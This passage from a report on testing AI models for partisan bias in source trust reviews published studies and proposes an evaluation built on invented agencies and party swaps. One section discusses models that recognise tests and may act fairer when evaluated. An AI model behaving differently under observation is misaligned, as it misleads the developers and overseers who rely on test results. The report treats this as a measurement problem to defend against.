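When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The agreement between the two models makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured its own company's models, but two graders trained on much the same text could share a political lean. Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers mainly US politics and single replies, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

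The best models now get nearly perfect scores on tests for partisan tilt. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from fairer handling of requests for funny political stories and for arguments to persuade the user, neither of which helps a model decide whether a police department is telling the truth.

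Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) is a little more relevant. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. It doesn't report which search results the models treated as reliable.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than the company's earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly charged conservative ones.

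OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. The company left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and choose sources, but after a shooting, those systems help determine whether the bystander's video reaches the model.

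Models look much less even-handed on a stricter test. Phan, Kim and colleagues (*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, 2026) gave models the same request about matched topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. One score measured whether the two answers used similar rhetoric, and another measured how helpful they were. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness. Grok 4.1 Fast did best among the commercial models, with 47.4% and 87.6%. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead.

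The two scores detect different ways a model can seem balanced when it isn't. A model that hedges everything is unhelpful even though its rhetoric is consistent, and one that argues whatever the user wants is helpful but slanted. However, some paired topics in the test, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, differ in substance, so accurate answers about them could need different caveats. An invented agency avoids this problem because its record is the same under either party.

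### Changing only the source's name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring partisan trust in sources. The researchers took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event, and had twelve models choose one of the three articles for each event. The models tended to pass over the right-leaning article even when the outlets' names were hidden, and showing the names increased the skew. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, so the models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

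Telling the models not to favour any outlet barely helped, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. The smaller models had weaker preferences. Most of the twelve models are small or old by current standards, so newer assistants could behave differently.

The swaps show that an outlet's name can matter more than the article's content. They don't show that the preference is unfair, because the name also carries information about the outlet's past accuracy. If the left-leaning and centrist outlets in the sample had better records, some preference for them would be justified. The swaps also tested which article a model chose, not whether it believed the article, and none of the outlets had just been caught in a forgery.

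In an older experiment, the stated nationality of a text's author changed how much models agreed with the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics and then rate their agreement with them under ten attributions, producing 192,000 ratings. When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%. When they attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics.

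DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the author was "a person", but 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason given in its explanations was that a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. By ordinary standards of evidence, someone who argues against their own government's position deserves more attention. The direction of the tilt also varied by subject. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. A test limited to one subject could therefore miss a tilt or get its direction wrong.

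Source labels don't always change a model's judgment. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 505 people comments containing logical fallacies. People rated the faulty reasoning about 3.4 out of 5 when the label said a human had written it, against 2.4 with no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much the same ratings under every label. This result may not extend to contested events, because the comments were politically neutral and a reader can judge an argument's logic without knowing who wrote it. Judging a claim that a man fired first depends heavily on the honesty of whoever makes it.

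*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) swaps the parties and leaders named in near-identical statements about American and Indian politicians. Some of the statements describe extreme acts, such as organising nationwide election fraud. This test can show which party a model associates with wrongdoing, but not whether the model would treat the same proof of wrongdoing equally for each party.

A tilt can also enter during search, before the model weighs any sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that the sites cited by every engine tested leaned left on average, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Traditional search engines leaned left too, so the cause may lie partly in the questions or in which sites are available on the web. A developer should therefore test the search step separately from the model.

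### A test with invented agencies

The following design is this report's own proposal, and no published study appears to have tried it. It uses invented sources, as Schuster and colleagues did, but real parties, because a model cannot have learned a bias about invented parties.

Each story has an invented agency, such as the Calder State Police, and an invented governor who appoints its chief. One version calls the governor a Democrat, another calls the same governor a Republican, and a control version mentions no party. The model then reads one of four histories:

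- The agency has a clean record.
- An anonymous post accuses the agency of cutting a recording, but offers no evidence.
- A court releases the original recording, which shows that the agency cut four seconds of gunfire from the version it published.
- The court releases the original, and the next day the agency publishes the full recording and names the official who made the cut.

The next part of the test is a statement about a new event, which has three versions. In the self-serving version, the Calder State Police say that a man fired first at their officers. In the routine version, they give the time and the road. In the third, the state's prison department says that an inmate attacked a guard first.

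Three party labels, four histories and three statements make 36 versions of each story. With 100 stories, three wordings of each question and ten repeats, a model would have to give 108,000 answers, well below the number of ratings Germani and Spitale collected.

The different wordings matter because a model's political answers can change with the phrasing. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. On the Kashmir dispute between India and Pakistan, eight of the nine changed sides when given at least one of three paraphrases. Changing the language shifted the models' answers more than any other method the researchers tried. Chupilkin found different leanings about the war in Ukraine even between Swedish and Mandarin, though neither is a language of the countries at war. A developer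 should therefore run the test in every major language its assistant supports.

The test should also swap the politics of the other people in the story. If the man the police shot was a left-wing protester, a model that seems biased against Republican officials may instead be biased toward the protester. The protester should therefore be left-wing in half the stories and right-wing in the other half, with governors of both parties in each half. The court that exposes the forgery should have no stated political connection, because the model might give less weight to proof from a judge the governor's opponents appointed.

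Press and participant sources should be tested the same way. An invented newspaper could have endorsed either Democrats or Republicans, and its reporter could have a clean record, face an accusation, or have invented a quotation that the paper then corrected or defended. The model would then judge another quotation from that reporter, the paper's listing of court dates, or a story by a different newspaper with the same owner. A bystander who volunteers for either party could have posted a video with gunfire added from another event. The model would then judge that person's next video, their account of when the event happened, and a video by someone else at the scene.

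Researchers should run each version in a new conversation, so that the model never sees both halves of a pair. They should ask for the probability that the man fired first, and separately ask "What happened?" as an ordinary user would. A model's stated trust in a source doesn't always match its choices, so researchers should also make it choose between the agency's account and a conflicting one, and count how often it chooses each.

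### Measuring the gap

The main measures are simple subtractions:

fall in belief = belief with a clean record − belief after proof

spillover = the same subtraction for a routine statement, or for another office's statement

recovery = (belief after a correction − belief after proof) ÷ fall in belief

gap = fall under one party − fall under the other

Suppose a model gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

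| Statement and history | Party A | Party B | No party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving, clean record | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Self-serving, accusation only | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Self-serving, proven falsification | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Self-serving, proven and corrected | 66% | 75% | 74% |
| Another office, clean record | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Another office, after the proof | 80% | 86% | 86% |

The model's belief in the agency's claim falls by 33 points under Party A, 20 under Party B and 23 without a party label. The Party A label therefore adds 10 points to the fall and the Party B label takes off 3, so most of the 13-point gap between the parties comes from extra suspicion of Party A. Spillover to the other office is also larger under Party A, at 11 points against 4. Belief recovers by about a quarter of the fall under both parties, so the model doesn't seem to treat their corrections differently.

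Percentage points can mislead near the top of the scale. A fall from 99% to 95% is only four points, but it cuts the odds from 99:1 to 19:1. The results should therefore also include the change in odds. In the example, the proof divides the odds by about seven under Party A and by about four under Party B.

The margin of error should depend on the number of stories, not the number of answers, because ten answers to the same story aren't independent evidence. Suppose the gap averages 13 points and typically varies by about 20 points from story to story. With 100 stories, the range for the average gap would be roughly 9 to 17 points. With only ten, it would be about −1 to 27, so there might be no tilt. Running the Party A version twice would show how large a gap chance alone produces.

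Averaging results across subjects can hide opposite errors. A model that was harsh on Republicans over police shootings and equally harsh on Democrats over health statistics could have an average gap of zero. The developer should report each subject separately and decide before the test how large a gap is acceptable.

A model could treat the parties identically and still weigh sources badly, for example by ignoring every forgery or by rejecting everything an agency says after a single forgery. To pass, it must also treat accusations, routine facts and self-serving claims as the proposed rule requires.

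### Replaying real events

Invented stories are simpler than real news, so a developer should also test the model on real events. Researchers would collect the documents that were available on each of several dates and ask the model the same question with each set. For New York's nursing-home deaths, the dates could be August 2020, when the Associated Press had already reported what the count left out, the days after the attorney general's report in January 2021, and the publication of the audit in March 2022. The documents have to be archived copies, because news sites often correct a page without changing its address.

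Graders should judge each answer by what the evidence supported on the date it was given, not by what later turned out to be true. If an assistant attributed a claim to an official before any video existed, its answer was correct even if the claim later proved false. Calling the official a liar at that stage would have been a guess that happened to be right.

The cases should include officials of both parties who were wrong and officials of both parties who were right. Otherwise a model could score well by distrusting one party. The Alex Pretti shooting, New York's count and the Charlie Kirk shooting cover three of the four combinations. Researchers still need a case in which Democratic officials gave a widely disputed account that turned out to be true. Kensington Palace's photograph would be a useful control because it involves no American party.

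A model's training data may already include how the test events turned out. Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, according to Anthropic, so it probably includes the Minneapolis videos and what people later concluded from them. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't reliably work. The best protection is to test with events from after the training data ends, but there are few of these, and each new model's training data rules out some of them.

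For older events, researchers can change the names, places, dates and incidental details. They should then ask the model what happened, without giving it any documents, and which real event the story resembles. If it answers correctly more often than chance, they should drop the case. Disguised cases also let researchers swap the party, though a swap may look implausible when a policy is closely tied to one side. Famous photographs are hard to disguise, so cases that use photographs should mostly be recent or obscure.

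### If one party has falsified more

Critics could object that equal treatment is inaccurate if one party's officials falsify evidence more often. The objection is serious because an assistant's first duty is to be right, and a difference in treatment that reflects the evidence isn't partisan tilt.

An assistant passes the test if it responds the same way to the same proof against an office, whichever party runs it. The two sides need not have the same number of discredited offices, because part of any imbalance may reflect the offices' own records. If one party's agencies forge more photographs, more of them will have a record of forgery, and it is fair for the assistant to doubt more of that party's claims.

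The objection is stronger for an office with no record. Suppose 20% of one party's offices would lie when it suited them, compared with 5% of the other's. In the illustrative trust calculation, an assistant should then start out 82% confident in a self-serving claim from the first party and 91% confident in one from the second. After a proven forgery, its confidence should fall to 55% and 58%. The fall should be smaller for the first party, 27 points compared with 33, because the assistant trusted it less to begin with. Under these assumptions, a higher rate of lying would justify lower initial trust but not a larger fall after the same proof.

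Nobody has reliable figures for how often each party's offices lie, and lists of exposed falsehoods, such as Just Security's, can't supply them. A developer that used such lists to decide how much weight a model gives each party's statements could easily build in its own political bias. The model would also discount an honest new official's statements because of what others in the same party had done, and the weights could quickly go out of date after an election.

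If one side's untested offices are less honest, an assistant that ignores party will trust them slightly too much until somebody catches them. This risk is acceptable because the rule already requires the assistant to attribute a discredited office's self-serving claims, and doing the same for untested offices would limit most of the damage. A developer should publish the accuracy results from the replays beside the gap from the invented stories, so that readers can see whether accuracy conflicts with treating the parties equally.

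### Who chooses the cases

The choice of real events for the test can be political. A set of immigration shootings would embarrass mainly Republicans, while one about pandemic rules might embarrass mainly Democrats. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing the rule for including events before they look for cases. They might list every event since 2020 in which a court, an auditor or an original file proved that a public office had altered evidence, then randomly draw an equal number of cases involving each party. Reviewers from both sides could nominate missing cases and object to weak ones in public.

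Equal numbers of cases about each party give the test enough data to measure how the model treats each one. They don't imply that the parties behave equally badly. Researchers should also recalculate the result with each case left out in turn, so that readers know if one famous scandal produces the whole gap. Chupilkin did this with ten matched topics about the war in Ukraine, and the ranking of countries barely changed.

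This objection applies much less to the invented stories, because every story appears under both parties. But someone still chooses the subjects, and a model that is fair about policing may be unfair about elections.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave more fairly when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently. Using these internal representations, a simple classifier could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well leading models detect tests, warns that this ability could make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use.

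Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But a model could recognise a test without saying so.

The proposed test contains clues that could show a model it is being tested. The Calder State Police don't exist, and a model with web search could find that out in seconds, so search has to stay off for the invented stories. A question like "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the man fired first?" also sounds like an exam. Asking "What happened?" is less suspicious, and the disguised replays contain the messy detail of real news. Developers could also compare the results with real conversations about officials of each party, with users' identities removed.

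If models mainly respond to detecting a test by appearing fairer, a 13-point gap in the test would be strong evidence of tilt, because the gap appeared despite that adjustment. A gap of zero would be weaker evidence of fairness.

### Equal belief, unequal wording

A model could give both parties' claims the same probability and still write about them differently. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. Putting the controversy last leaves a worse impression of the speaker than putting the applause last, though the facts are the same. In an answer about a shooting, a model might write that one party's police "said" the man fired first and the other's "claimed" it. It might also mention the old forgery in the opening sentence for one side and in the last sentence for the other.

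The answers to "What happened?" can reveal partisan tilt. Graders would record whether the model attributed the claim, which verb it used, where it mentioned the forgery and how many words of doubt it added. The paired answers differ only in the party label, so a program can replace both parties' names with "Party X" before anyone grades them. Replacing names wouldn't hide the side in tests that ask for arguments about abortion or gun control, because the arguments themselves reveal it. People from both parties should also grade a sample, in case the grading models share a blind spot.

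If the probabilities match but "claimed" appears twice as often for one party, the fault is in the model's wording. The developer should correct the model's instructions or training on wording without changing its records of which sources are discredited.
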